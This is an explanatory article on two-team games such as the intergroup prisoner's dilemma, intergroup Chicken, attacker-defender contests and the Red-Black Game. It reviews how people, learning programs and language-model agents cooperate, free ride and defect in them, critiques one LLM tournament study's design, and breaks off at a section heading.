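# Two-team games as experiments on coordination and defection

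## Two-team contests and four meanings of defection

A two-team contest is a game in which each player belongs to one of two sides and each player's result depends on what both sides do. Psychologists have long run such contests with paid volunteers. Computer scientists now run them too, with programs that learn by trial and error and with agents that use a large language model to choose their moves. These researchers want to know when team members work together, when they hold back, and when they turn on a partner on either side.

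A contest small enough to work out on paper introduces most of the vocabulary. Take two teams, A and B, with three members each. Every member starts with 2 points and chooses in private, at the same moment as the other five, whether to keep the points or pay them toward the team's effort. When the two teams have equal numbers of payers, all six players receive a prize of 3 points. Each extra payer on one side adds 1 point to the prize of every member of that team, including those who paid nothing, and takes 1 point from every member of the other team. If *a* players in A pay and *b* players in B pay, a member of A ends with

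(points kept) + 3 + (*a* − *b*).

The six people are the *players*. A *strategy* is a plan that fixes what a player does each time she has to choose. Here she chooses only once, so her strategy is either "pay" or "keep". A *payoff* is the value of the outcome to the player. Points represent that value here, which is a simplification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a payoff to cover whatever the player cares about in the outcome, including feelings of guilt, so someone who hates letting teammates down has a different payoff from the one on the score sheet.

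In points alone, a player who pays gives up 2 points and raises her own prize by 1, whatever the other five do. Keeping is therefore the *dominant* choice, meaning that it scores better than paying against every combination of choices by the others. If all six keep, each ends with 5 points, and anyone who paid instead would drop to 4. That makes "everyone keeps" a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only her own.

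A game is *zero-sum* when one side's gain always equals the other side's loss, as in chess. The prizes in this contest are zero-sum, since each payment shifts 3 points in total from one team to the other, but the contest as a whole is not, because the payer also gives up 2 points that nobody receives. If all six players pay, the teams tie and everyone ends with 3 points instead of 5. Both teams would gain from a truce, which could not happen in a zero-sum game.

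### The two-person prisoner's dilemma

The words "cooperate" and "defect" come from an older two-player game, the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tried the game in early 1950 by persuading two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency in return for a confession. To cooperate is to stay silent, and to defect is to confess and leave the accomplice to serve the sentence.

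With the numbers that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, and with Row's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection is therefore dominant for Row, and by the same reasoning for Column. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would get 2 if they both cooperated. The same result holds for any payoffs in the order *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, *R* is the reward for joint cooperation, *P* is the punishment for joint defection, and *S* is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

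With only two players there is no doubt about whom a defector defects against.

### What teams add

The six-player contest contains this dilemma twice. The first is between the teams, when each acts as a single player and its three members all pay or all keep. The second is within team A, when every member of B keeps. The table gives the points per person in both cases, alongside the outcomes for the two prisoners.

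| Who is choosing | Defect alone (*T*) | All cooperate (*R*) | All defect (*P*) | Cooperate alone (*S*) | "Cooperate" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prisoner facing the other | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | stay silent |
| Team A facing team B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | keep |
| A member of A facing her teammates | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | pay |

The payoffs have the same order in every row, but the last column changes. A player who keeps their points cooperates with the other team and defects against their own. Researchers call a contest with this pattern an intergroup prisoner's dilemma.

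Hurwitz and Roger (1993), in *Team Games as Models of Intergroup Conflicts*, pointed out that standard two-person games treat each group as one player, which hides the difficulty of getting a group's members to act, while standard many-player games leave out the rival group. The psychologist Gary Bornstein built a research program to address this gap. Bornstein (2002), in *Intergroup Conflict*, distinguished what is rational for the individual, for the group, and for both groups together, and asked which prevails when they conflict. In the example, the individual does best by keeping, the team does best if all its members pay, and the six players as a whole do best if nobody pays.

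In many two-team contests, teammates have no conflict of interest. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes zero-sum contests between two teams in which the agents within each team collaborate. When teammates share a single reward, none of them can profit at the others' expense. They can still fail, for instance because two of them go after the same target and leave another unguarded. This is a failure of *coordination*, the matching of one player's actions to another's, and it can happen without selfishness. The classic example is the stag hunt, where two hunters catch a deer only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the deer, but each may settle for the hare if unsure what the other will do. A team that plays badly may have a coordination problem, a defector, or both, and we can't tell which from the final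 score.

### One word for four acts

Published studies apply the word "defection" to at least four kinds of behavior.

*Free riding* means withholding costly effort from one's own team while sharing in what the team wins. It can happen without a rival team, as in the public goods game, which Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, describes as standard in behavioral economics. Members of a single group contribute to a fund, and the experimenter doubles it and divides it among all of them regardless of who contributed. A member who contributes nothing ends up with more than those who contribute. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), the "defectors" are language models that contribute few or none of their 20 tokens.

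*Between-team defection* is a team's choice to exploit the other team instead of cooperating with it. Team A defects in this sense when all its members pay while the rival team holds back. Studies with one agent per side use the word similarly. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), a customer or supplier defects by failing to comply with the contract between them. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed about 94% of the customers' defections as deliberate, but only about 56% of the suppliers', so a count of broken contracts includes failures to deliver as well as deliberate defections.

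In politics, a defector is usually someone who has *switched sides* by openly leaving one team for another. The six-player contest has no such move, so an experimenter who wants to study it must add one. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put language-model agents in arbitrary groups and let some agents give up 3 of their 10 points to change teams. Switching need not involve shirking, since a player can contribute in full to one team before switching and to the other afterward.

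The remaining act is *secretly working for the other side*. A *hidden opponent* appears to belong to a team but wins when that team loses, as in hidden-role games such as Avalon and Among Us. The word "defection" fits this act least well, because most of these games assign the role before play begins. A hidden opponent who wrecks the team's plans is therefore loyal to her assigned side, and only her supposed teammates experience her actions as treachery.

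Other labels each cover more than one of these acts. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) describe *Fig*, a system that builds and alters games to draw out chosen behaviors from language models. They use "betrayal" for cases where an agent breaks a commitment, drops a working partnership or goes against what its partners have come to expect, and stands to gain by doing so. That could include a broken truce between teams or a broken promise to a teammate, but it arguably excludes a free rider who never led anyone to expect a contribution. They define sabotage as deliberately reducing another agent's ability to achieve its objective, which covers both a hidden opponent and an honest competitor who blocks a rival's path. A sabotage rate from one game and a defection rate from another may therefore be largely unrelated.

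### Loyal to one group, disloyal to another

Suppose teams A and B have reached a truce in which nobody pays and everyone earns 5 points a round. If one member of A then pays, she drops to 4, her two teammates rise to 6, and each member of B falls to 4. This is generous to her teammates but an attack on team B. Suppose instead that all six have been paying and earning 3 points each. If one member of A stops, he rises to 4, his teammates fall to 2, and the members of B rise to 4. He has let down his team and, whatever his motive, helped team B.

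This makes contribution totals hard to interpret. In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, Goren and Bornstein ran a contest between teams of three and noted that low contributions can reflect either a failure to mobilize the members of each group or successful cooperation between the groups. Telling these apart takes more evidence, such as whether the members stopped contributing together or one by one.

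A member of team A may be a hidden opponent, who secretly wins when A loses. She will keep her points, just as a free rider does, so her teammates also cannot tell from her choices in the basic contest which of the two she is.

### Why researchers use games

An experimenter can settle that last question by refunding the 2 points to anyone who pays and keeping every other rule the same. Payers then lose nothing and still raise their own prize by 1, so a free rider has every reason to pay, but a hidden opponent still does not. Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely remove one motive while holding the rest of the situation constant, which is much of the case for studying conflict through games. Milinski describes the general method as manipulating the rules and observing what the players choose.

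Changing one rule of a game can change the finding. Chen first had agents divide points between a member of their own group and a member of the other group, with nothing for themselves. When Chen added the option of keeping points, favoritism from a group label alone shrank in every model that had shown a large effect. Gu and colleagues likewise compare altered games with matched control games where these are available.

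Games also let the experimenter set the payoffs, and so know which choice is dominant, where the equilibria are, and when players depart from them. The same contest can be run many times, which shows how behavior changes with experience and how much of a result is luck. But games are simple, which leaves some doubt about how much of what they show applies to messier settings.

### People, learning programs and language-model agents

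Human players usually earn real money. The students in Goren and Bornstein's experiment earned about $9 on average, and the experimenters neither told them to maximize their earnings nor used the words "cooperation" and "defection". People also bring their own ideas about fairness and loyalty, which partly explains why they are interesting to study and why the points on the screen may not be their true payoffs. Experiments with people are also expensive, and this one needed 120 students to produce 20 contests.

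Programs trained by *reinforcement learning* start from a different place. The program observes the state of the game, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many plays it adjusts its *policy*, the rule that links situations to actions, so as to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The designer chooses the reward, so there is no guessing about what the training favors. It can be much harder to say what the program has learned. Du and colleagues note that when a whole team shares one reward, the number does not show whose action earned it, and a useless teammate can collect the same reward as a good one.

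In a *language-model agent*, a large language model chooses the actions and writes the messages, typically after reading the rules and payoffs as text. Some of these agents now play in teams. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), one team defends a region against a team of intruders, and in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), competing groups play a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Language-model agents are cheap enough to run in very large numbers. Chen's results, for example, come from about 4,400 small societies of agents, most with eight members.

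It is less clear what a payoff means to such an agent than to a student or a trained program. The points are words in a prompt, and how the agent treats them may depend a good deal on the rest of the prompt. Gu and colleagues told their players to "play to win the game", an instruction that the students in Jerusalem never received. An agent may also follow a habit that has little to do with the game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), several models correctly ranked two choices by payoff when asked separately, and changed the ranking as the risk in the game changed, but kept contributing the same amount. This kind of cooperation looks the same in the scores as cooperation that responds to incentives, but it could be much easier to exploit.

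For all three kinds of player, the evidence has to show whether coordination comes from shared payoffs, talk among teammates, long training together, or pressure from a rival. Each kind of defection needs a separate explanation, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Making it easier to contribute should get a free rider to contribute again, but it will not change what a hidden opponent does, and it could help a team that is set on exploiting its rival. The remaining question is whether any of these explanations holds outside the game, where nobody gives people a table of payoffs or tells them which team they are on.

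## Payoffs that set a member against the team

Gary Bornstein used the name *team games* for contests in which the members of each side have a conflict among themselves as well as with the other side. The contest between teams A and B is one of these. To compare it with its relatives, call each member's 2 points a token. As before, a contributed token gives 1 point to everyone on the contributor's team and takes 1 from each opponent, so its effects are:

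| | Change in points |
|---|---|
| The contributor | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| Her team of three | −2 + 3 = +1 |
| The opposing team | −3 |
| All six players | −2 |

Suppose contributing costs *c*, gives *b* to each of the *n* members of the contributor's team, and takes *b* from each of *n* opponents. The contributor's own payoff changes by *b* − *c*, her team's total by *nb* − *c*, and the total for both teams by −*c*. The game is an intergroup prisoner's dilemma whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*. In the example, *b* is 1, *c* is 2 and *nb* is 3. With only two members on each side, a team would break even on each token and have no reason to fight.

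If a contribution takes nothing from the opponents, the game becomes a single-group public goods dilemma. The contributor still loses 1 and her team still gains 1, so experimenters can switch the harm to the other team on or off without changing the incentives inside the team. A selfish player should keep her token in both versions. A player who cares about everyone equally should contribute in the single-group version and keep her token in the contest. If people contribute more when there is a rival, neither selfishness nor equal concern for everyone can explain the increase.

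### Prizes and threats

In another team game, the intergroup public goods game, the team with more contributors wins a prize. Suppose each winner gets 6 points, each member of a tied team gets 3, and losers get nothing, while a kept token is still worth 2. If nobody contributes, everyone has 5 points, but a lone contributor would win the prize for her team and finish with 6. If all six contribute, everyone has 3 points, and a member who kept her token would finish with 2 because her team would lose. Full contribution is therefore a Nash equilibrium and zero contribution is not, the reverse of the intergroup prisoner's dilemma.

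In the intergroup public goods contest, a member gains by contributing when her token would turn a loss into a tie or a tie into a win. People seem to respond to this incentive. In *The Effect of Repeated Play in the IPG and IPD Team Games*, Bornstein, Erev and Goren (1994) found that players were twice as likely to contribute in this contest as in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma.

Intergroup Chicken is about threats. In ordinary Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both crash. Each driver's best move is therefore the opposite of the other's. To model strikes and military confrontations, Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir designed a game in which people play Chicken between teams and within them at the same time (*Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, 1996). Each team wants the other to back down,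 but if a team has to yield, each member wants a teammate to do it.

Bornstein and colleagues compared a game between two teams of two with a two-person game and a single-group game for four. Players could signal before each round whether they meant to cooperate. They cooperated considerably less in the team game than in either of the others. The four-person game poses a coordination problem of the same size, so the researchers attribute most of the extra competitiveness to the team game's strategic structure rather than to the number of players.

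| Game | Best for the member | Best for the team | Best for all players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-group dilemma | Keep | All contribute | All contribute |
| Intergroup prisoner's dilemma | Keep | All contribute | All keep |
| Intergroup public goods game | Contribute if it will change the result | Beat the rival with as few tokens as possible | All keep |
| Intergroup Chicken | Leave the yielding to a teammate, unless nobody else will yield | Hold out if the rival will yield, otherwise yield | Avoid a clash in which neither side yields |

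### Contribution with and without a rival

Bornstein and Ben-Yossef compared the intergroup prisoner's dilemma with a matched single-group dilemma in 1994. According to Dengler and Mahl's *Experimentvorstellung*, a German presentation of the experiment, 90 male students at the Hebrew University played in sets of six without communicating. Each student had 5 shekels to keep or contribute. Five sets played a contest between two teams of three, in which each contribution added 3 shekels to every team member's bonus. The other ten played single-group versions, half with higher payoffs and half with lower ones. Students contributed about 1.8 times as often in the contest as in the low-payoff version and 2.3 times as often as in the high-payoff version. They also expected more contributions from others. That expectation gives a selfish player no reason to contribute, since he earns more by keeping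 his money whatever the others do, but it may encourage someone who likes to contribute when others do.

The effect faded when Bornstein, Winter and Goren (1996), in *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, had people play both games for 40 rounds. Those with a rival team contributed more at first, but contributions fell as play went on and the difference disappeared. Goren and Bornstein attribute this kind of decline to simple learning, in which players repeat choices that have paid well, and keeping always pays better than contributing would have. Computer simulations of players who learn this way closely reproduce the decline. On this account, people start out inclined to rally behind their team, but gradually lose that inclination as they learn from the payoffs.

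A much later experiment did not find the initial boost. In *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, Weisel and Zultan had 444 people in Jena make a single decision in groups of three. Contributing cost 50 units and gave 30 to each member of the group, the same proportions as in 1994. Contribution was 38.3% in the single-group dilemma and 41.7% in the contest, a difference well within the range of chance.

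Weisel and Zultan also tested whether people fight because their team is under threat or because they can hurt the other team, by adding an asymmetric contest in which only one team's contributions harmed the other. They described each game in two ways, keeping the payoffs identical. Some participants saw a table of payoffs based on the difference between the teams' contributions, while others read how much each contribution would give to or take from each individual.

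| Position of the participant's team | Contributed, team comparison | Contributed, harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| No harm in either direction | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Each team can harm the other | 41.7% | 22.2% |
| Can harm, cannot suffer harm | 37.5% | 43.9% |
| Can suffer harm, cannot harm | 60.4% | 26.3% |

Contributions changed little when people could hurt the other team, but a lot when the other team could hurt them. The direction of that change depended on the wording of the instructions. People under threat contributed more when the instructions compared the teams, at least if they could not harm the other team in return. They put their own interests first and contributed less when the instructions described harm to individuals. Weisel and Zultan suggest that the 1994 students may have been more pro-social than their own participants, because the more generous of their participants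 contributed more with a rival team present when the instructions compared the teams. The statistical support for that pattern was weak, however, and nobody measured generosity in 1994.

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) reported in *Between-group competition and human cooperation* that competition between groups resolves the public goods dilemma and raises overall productivity. But Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017) pointed out in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* that awarding a prize to the group that gives more also creates a threshold. One member's contribution can lift the group over that threshold, which gives even a selfish member an occasional reason to contribute.

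To separate the two, they recruited 2,828 people online and put them in groups of ten. Each person had 30 units and could give any part to a fund that the experimenters doubled and shared equally. In the first of four studies, people gave 52% of their units when there was no prize and 65% when their group competed with another for a prize of 10 units each. They gave 70% when their group only had to beat a total that another group had reached earlier, and so could win without anyone else losing anything. The second study added a randomly chosen target that involved no other group, and people gave 71%, against 72% under competition. A third study ruled out the mention of a target number as the explanation, and a fourth found the same pattern with a symbolic prize.

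The payoffs suggest that the threshold is more than a financial incentive. Someone who gives all 30 units gets 6 back from the fund, so contributing everything costs 24 units for a prize worth 10. Giving 5 units costs only 4 and could decide the result, but average contributions were far higher than that. People may try harder when they have a target to beat.

This criticism applies to contests for a prize, but it does not explain the doubling that Bornstein and Ben-Yossef found, because each contribution in their game changed the payoffs by the same amount and there was no threshold to reach. Bornstein and Erev (1994), in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, review an experiment that traced at least part of the increase under rivalry to motivation rather than the payoff structure. But the effect Bornstein and Ben-Yossef found was absent in Jena and disappeared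 after 40 rounds elsewhere, so the evidence for a lasting effect of rivalry in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma is weak.

In *Unity through rivalry* (2026), Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen had pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma either on their own or in a tournament against another pair, with no money for winning. First-round cooperation was 38.7% without the tournament and 54.9% with it, according to Decision Lab's *Unity through rivalry*, a summary from Stringhi's research group. The effect grew as people gained experience, the opposite of what happened over Bornstein's 40 rounds. Players moved from always defecting to a strategy called Grim, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects once and then never cooperates again.

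A difference between the two games could explain this. In a repeated game between two partners, each can punish the other, so cooperation can survive once it starts. In a team of three with a common effort, a member who withholds a contribution to punish a free rider also hurts the loyal teammate and helps the enemy. A rival may help start cooperation but do much less to sustain it when the payoffs work against it. In the experiments of Jordan and colleagues, a symbolic prize for meeting a target with no rival involved also raised giving, so a pair playing against a target score might have improved as much as a pair playing against another pair.

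### Talk within the team

Team members who talk to each other can promise to contribute. Goren and Bornstein ran 20 contests with the same payoffs as the token example. In half of them, teammates could talk for six minutes before the first of 60 rounds and for a minute or two before each later round, but the two teams could not talk to each other. Players who could talk to their teammates contributed 63% of the time, compared with 25% for those who could not.

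Hardly any of the contests with talking resembled the average. Most began with high contributions. In four of the contests, both teams eventually stopped contributing, and in three of these they earned the maximum possible over the last 30 rounds. In another three, nearly everyone contributed to the end and the players earned close to the minimum. The remaining three fell in between. Among the silent teams, contributions mostly declined gradually without quite stopping.

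An abrupt stop in contributions therefore indicates a truce, while a slow decline indicates that free riding is spreading. Members also clearly retaliated in the peaceful contests. They contributed 86% of the time if anyone on the other team had contributed in the previous round, and 4% of the time if nobody had.

Teams could communicate peaceful intentions only through their choices, and they succeeded by dropping from three contributors to none in a single round. When a team went from three to two, the other side never responded in kind. Opponents cannot tell a team that has decided to contribute less from one with a free rider, and their best response to a weakening team is to press the advantage. Goren and Bornstein conclude that a team has to be cohesive before it can make peace. Members of the peaceful teams never voiced distrust of one another, which fits this conclusion, but there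 were only four such contests, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

Discussion dealt with free riding, but it did not determine whether a team would use its unity to exploit its rival or to cooperate with it. Goren and Bornstein's players still chose individually after each discussion. Teams that must make one joint decision, for example by vote, have a somewhat different problem.

### Helping one's own side without harming the other

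A player who contributes in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma helps her team and hurts the other in the same act, so her choice does not reveal which of the two she wanted. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate"*, separated the motives with a variant they named the *maximizing difference* game. It gives each member two pools to contribute to. With the token payoffs from above, the choices are:

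| Where the token goes | The member | Her team | The opposing team | All six players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-group pool | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between-group pool | −1 | +1 | −3 | −2 |

Whichever pool a member contributes to, she gives up the same amount and her team gets the same benefit. She has no reason to choose the between-group pool unless she wants the other team to lose points or wants to widen the gap between the teams.

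People contributed almost entirely to the within-group pool. When members could talk beforehand, they gave more to that pool but no more to the one that harmed the other team. In the ordinary game, members can help their teammates only by hurting opponents, so much of what looks like aggression there could be loyalty to the team.

Researchers still dispute how general this finding is. Weisel and Zultan note that experiments with the two-pool game have always described the effects on individuals, the same kind of wording that made people withdraw from conflict in their own study. A table comparing the teams might bring out more hostility, but they leave that test to future work. Other researchers have looked for hostility by changing the situation. The experiment in *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* added a cue that an attack would benefit one's own group,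 but this made no detectable difference.

Who the opponents are probably matters more. Arbitrary groups in a laboratory have no history of conflict. In *The effects of psychosocial stress on intergroup resource allocation*, researchers instead told German participants that their opponents supported the right-wing populist party AfD. They chose political groups because earlier work had found that people harm the other side when the division is political. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* found, however, that exposure to an opportunity to help the other group reduced the inclination to harm it.

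### Attack and defense

In Bornstein's contests the two teams have the same options, so a contribution might be meant to take from the other team or to stop the other team from taking. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, assigned each aim to a different team. Three attackers faced three defenders, and every player had 20 units to keep or put into their team's pool. Whatever went into the pools was lost. If the attackers' pool was larger, they took everything the defenders had kept and divided it equally among themselves. Otherwise, players on both teams left with what they had kept.

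The two teams have different incentives to free ride. An attacker who contributes nothing keeps her 20 units if the attack fails and shares the spoils if it succeeds. A defender who contributes nothing keeps his 20 units if the defense holds but loses them all if it fails.

Neither side has a dominant choice. Attackers who knew the size of the defense would beat it by one unit or contribute nothing, and defenders who knew the size of the attack would match it exactly if that was worth the cost. The equilibria are therefore in *mixed strategies*, in which players choose at random among several amounts with particular probabilities. In equilibrium, attackers contribute 10.15 units on average and defenders 9.77, and the attack succeeds about 32% of the time.

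Across 46 contests with 276 people, attackers contributed about 2.4 units less than predicted and defenders about 0.9 units more. Attacks succeeded only 22.5% of the time. Two further treatments tested explanations for these results.

In the first treatment, members could pay to fine a teammate after seeing what each had contributed. The share of attackers who contributed nothing fell from 23% to 13%, and attackers' contributions rose, but they did not win more often, so the extra money was wasted. In the second treatment, team members chose one after another and could see what those before them had done. This did not raise contributions significantly, but it brought the attackers' contributions closer together and raised their success rate from 20% to 35%. Free riding was a smaller obstacle than bad timing, because an attack pays only if the team commits enough in the same round, and an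 attacker who gives a lot while her teammates hold back wastes her units.

Stronger defense is consistent with only half of the findings from Jena. People there contributed most when their team was under threat and could not retaliate, but describing the same threat as harm to individuals made them contribute less. The attacker-defender game may avoid this drop because a defender can protect his own units only by helping to protect everyone's.

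*Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021), a review mostly of contests between individuals, reports that both attackers and defenders spend more than the equilibrium predicts. At equilibrium, players with 10 units each would never spend more than 6, but people often do. These contests destroy about 40% of the players' joint wealth. The review also reports that individuals given the hormone oxytocin invested less in attack than those given a placebo. This effect appears to reverse in teams. *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* reports that the hormone promoted coordinated attacks when given to men in three-person teams, in 80 contests with 480 participants.

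Circumstances outside the contest can also affect how often players attack. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* reports more attacks when players faced a random risk of losing their endowments, as a farmer might lose a crop to a bad harvest. In all these experiments, however, the experimenter decides who attacks and when. Attackers who could choose their moment might win a good deal more often than one time in four.

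### Language-model agents in three tournaments

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (August 2025), Filippo Tonini and Lukas Galke tested an idea from research on people, that repeated interaction and competition between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone. Six agents, all running the same language model, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. The prompts called the two choices "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid suggesting which was cooperative. An agent could end a match early, and every five rounds it drafted a plan, criticized it and revised it.

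Tonini and Galke ran three kinds of tournament with six agents. In the first, there were no teams and every agent played every other, for 15 matches. In the second, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against the other team, for 9 matches. In the third, they had the same teams but played everyone, so 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates. Each tournament was run five times with each of three small open models. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

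| Model | No teams | Rival team only | Rival team and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined tournament, and Tonini and Galke conclude that competition between groups can increase cooperation. They discount the exception, Cogito, partly because it did worse on questions about the rules and the state of play.

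The middle column fits this conclusion poorly, since adding a rival team without adding matches between teammates barely changed cooperation in Qwen3 and lowered it in Phi4. The comparison also does not separate the effect of competition from that of repetition, because agents in all three tournaments played repeated rounds against each opponent.

A more serious problem is that the agents' instructions changed along with the tournament. Without teams, the prompt told each agent to get the highest personal score. With only the rival team to play, the goal was the highest group score, defined as the sum of the members' points. In the combined tournament it was the highest group and personal score. The change of goal matters most when two teammates meet. According to the prompt, two agents who cooperate get 3 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator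 gets nothing. For a team that adds up its members' points, the results of one round between teammates are:

| | Teammate cooperates | Teammate defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 6 | 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating with a teammate is better for the team's total whatever the teammate does, so there is no longer a dilemma. An agent that follows its instructions should cooperate with teammates even without a rival team. Against an outsider, defecting in any single round is still best for both the team's total and the agent's own score.

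Adding matches between teammates could therefore produce the headline result. If Phi4 agents cooperated with outsiders 13% of the time in the combined tournament, as they did in the rival-only one, and all matches lasted equally long, they would have had to cooperate with teammates about 88% of the time to reach the overall rate of 43%. For Qwen3, the same calculation gives about 45%. These figures are rough because agents could leave matches early, but they are consistent with Tonini and Galke's report that the increase came mainly from matches within teams and that the gap between teammates and outsiders was widest for Phi4.

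They emphasize the first round of each match, when the prompt hid the opponent's identity and team. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of these first rounds in the combined tournament, compared with 27% without teams and 26% with only the rival team. Phi4's figures were 43%, 29% and 29%. Two of each agent's five opponents were teammates in the combined tournament, while none were in the rival-only tournament, so the higher rates may reflect the chance of meeting a teammate rather than more generosity to strangers.

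That chance of meeting a teammate can be enough to justify cooperating. Let *q* be the probability that an unknown opponent cooperates. Looking only at the first round and only at the team's total, cooperating instead of defecting gains 3 − 2*q* points on average if the opponent is a teammate and loses 1 + *q* if it is an outsider. With a 40% chance of a teammate, the expected change is

0.4(3 − 2*q*) − 0.6(1 + *q*) = 0.6 − 1.4*q*,

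which is positive as long as *q* is below about 43%. The rates for Qwen3 and Phi4 were at or just under that level. This may be a coincidence, since the agents also had personal scores to think about and later rounds to play. Still, it means that cooperation with unknown opponents could rise without any change in how agents feel about competition or strangers. The first-round evidence is also less precise: for both models, the 95% intervals for the combined and no-team tournaments overlap.

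The payoffs differ between the article and the prompt. The article's table gives 0 points to each of two defectors and −1 to a lone cooperator, while the prompt gives 1 and 0. Both sets of numbers make a prisoner's dilemma, and the gain from defecting in any one round is the same. But sustained cooperation earns each agent 3 points more per round than mutual defection under the article's table, and only 2 more under the prompt, so the agents had less reason to build a cooperative relationship than the table suggests. If all the tournaments used the same payoffs, this discrepancy would not explain the differences between them, but anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which numbers to use.

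A fairer test would keep all 15 matches and the same stated goal, and add or remove only the competition. One version could ask agents in two teams to maximize their own team's total, but never rank the teams against each other. If teammates cooperated just as much without the ranking, the shared goal would explain their cooperation. Another version could keep the goal of a high personal score and tell agents that the teams are rivals. If teammates then cooperated more, that would be much better evidence that rivalry has an effect, because each agent would still gain by defecting against its own side.

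## Teams that decide by discussion and vote

A binding vote removes free riding because the team makes one choice and every member gets the same result. Nobody can keep her points while her teammates give up theirs. Members argue over what the team should do, and those who lose the vote are bound by it, so a team of five may defect even though two of its members wanted to cooperate.

In a team of five, a member's vote decides the outcome only when the other four split two to two. If each of those four votes to cooperate with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of such a split is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², which is 37.5% when *p* is 0.5 and about 15% when *p* is 0.2. When most of the team leans strongly one way, a dissenter's vote is therefore unlikely to change the outcome, and she has to persuade her teammates.

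### The Red-Black Game

The Red-Black Game comes from a 1969 handbook of group training exercises by J. William Pfeiffer and John Jones. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play it. Two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round, each team discusses and votes on whether to choose Black (cooperate) or Red (defect), and both teams make their choices at the same time.

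| | Other team plays Black | Other team plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Team plays Black** | 3, 3 | −6, 6 |
| **Team plays Red** | 6, −6 | −3, −3 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma between teams. Whatever the other team does, a team that plays Black instead of Red scores 3 points fewer and gives the other team 9 more. Red is therefore dominant in a single round for a team that cares about its own score, while Black always adds 6 to the combined score.

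Rounds 5, 8 and 10 count three, five and ten times, and the other seven count once, so the game is worth 25 ordinary rounds. Two teams that always cooperate finish with 25 × 3 = 75 points each. If they cooperate for nine rounds, each has 45 points before the last round. A team that then plays Red against Black gains 60 and ends on 105, leaving its partner on −15.

| Team A plays | Team B plays | A | B | Both |
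|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black throughout | Black throughout | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Red in round 10 only | Black throughout | 105 | −15 | 90 |
| Red in rounds 5, 8 and 10 | Black throughout | 129 | −87 | 42 |
| Red throughout | Black throughout | 150 | −150 | 0 |
| Red throughout | Red throughout | −75 | −75 | −150 |

The threat of retaliation can deter defection in every round but the last. A team that defects in round 5 gains 9 points, but if both teams then play Red for the rest of the game, it loses 108 points, or 6 for each of the 18 ordinary rounds that the remaining rounds are worth. Defecting in round 8 gains 15 points and puts 66 at risk. Defecting in round 10 gains 30, and the other team has no later round in which to retaliate. Teams that foresee a betrayal in round 10 have less reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Two teams that each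 want only their own highest score, and know that the other does too, should therefore play Red throughout.

Human groups often fall into mutual defection without reasoning their way to it. *Using the Red-Blue Exercise to Facilitate Learning About Complex Systems* (Simpson, 2000) describes a similar training game in which groups of about six have seven rounds to avoid a negative score, and few succeed. A group that makes the trusting choice and loses by it feels wronged and retaliates, while the group that gained decides that its victim was foolish. The rules let representatives meet after the second round, but by then groups often decline because they think they already know what the others will do. These are a teacher's classroom observations, with no comparison group of individual players, so they cannot show whether playing as a group made the results worse.

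### Groups compete harder than individuals

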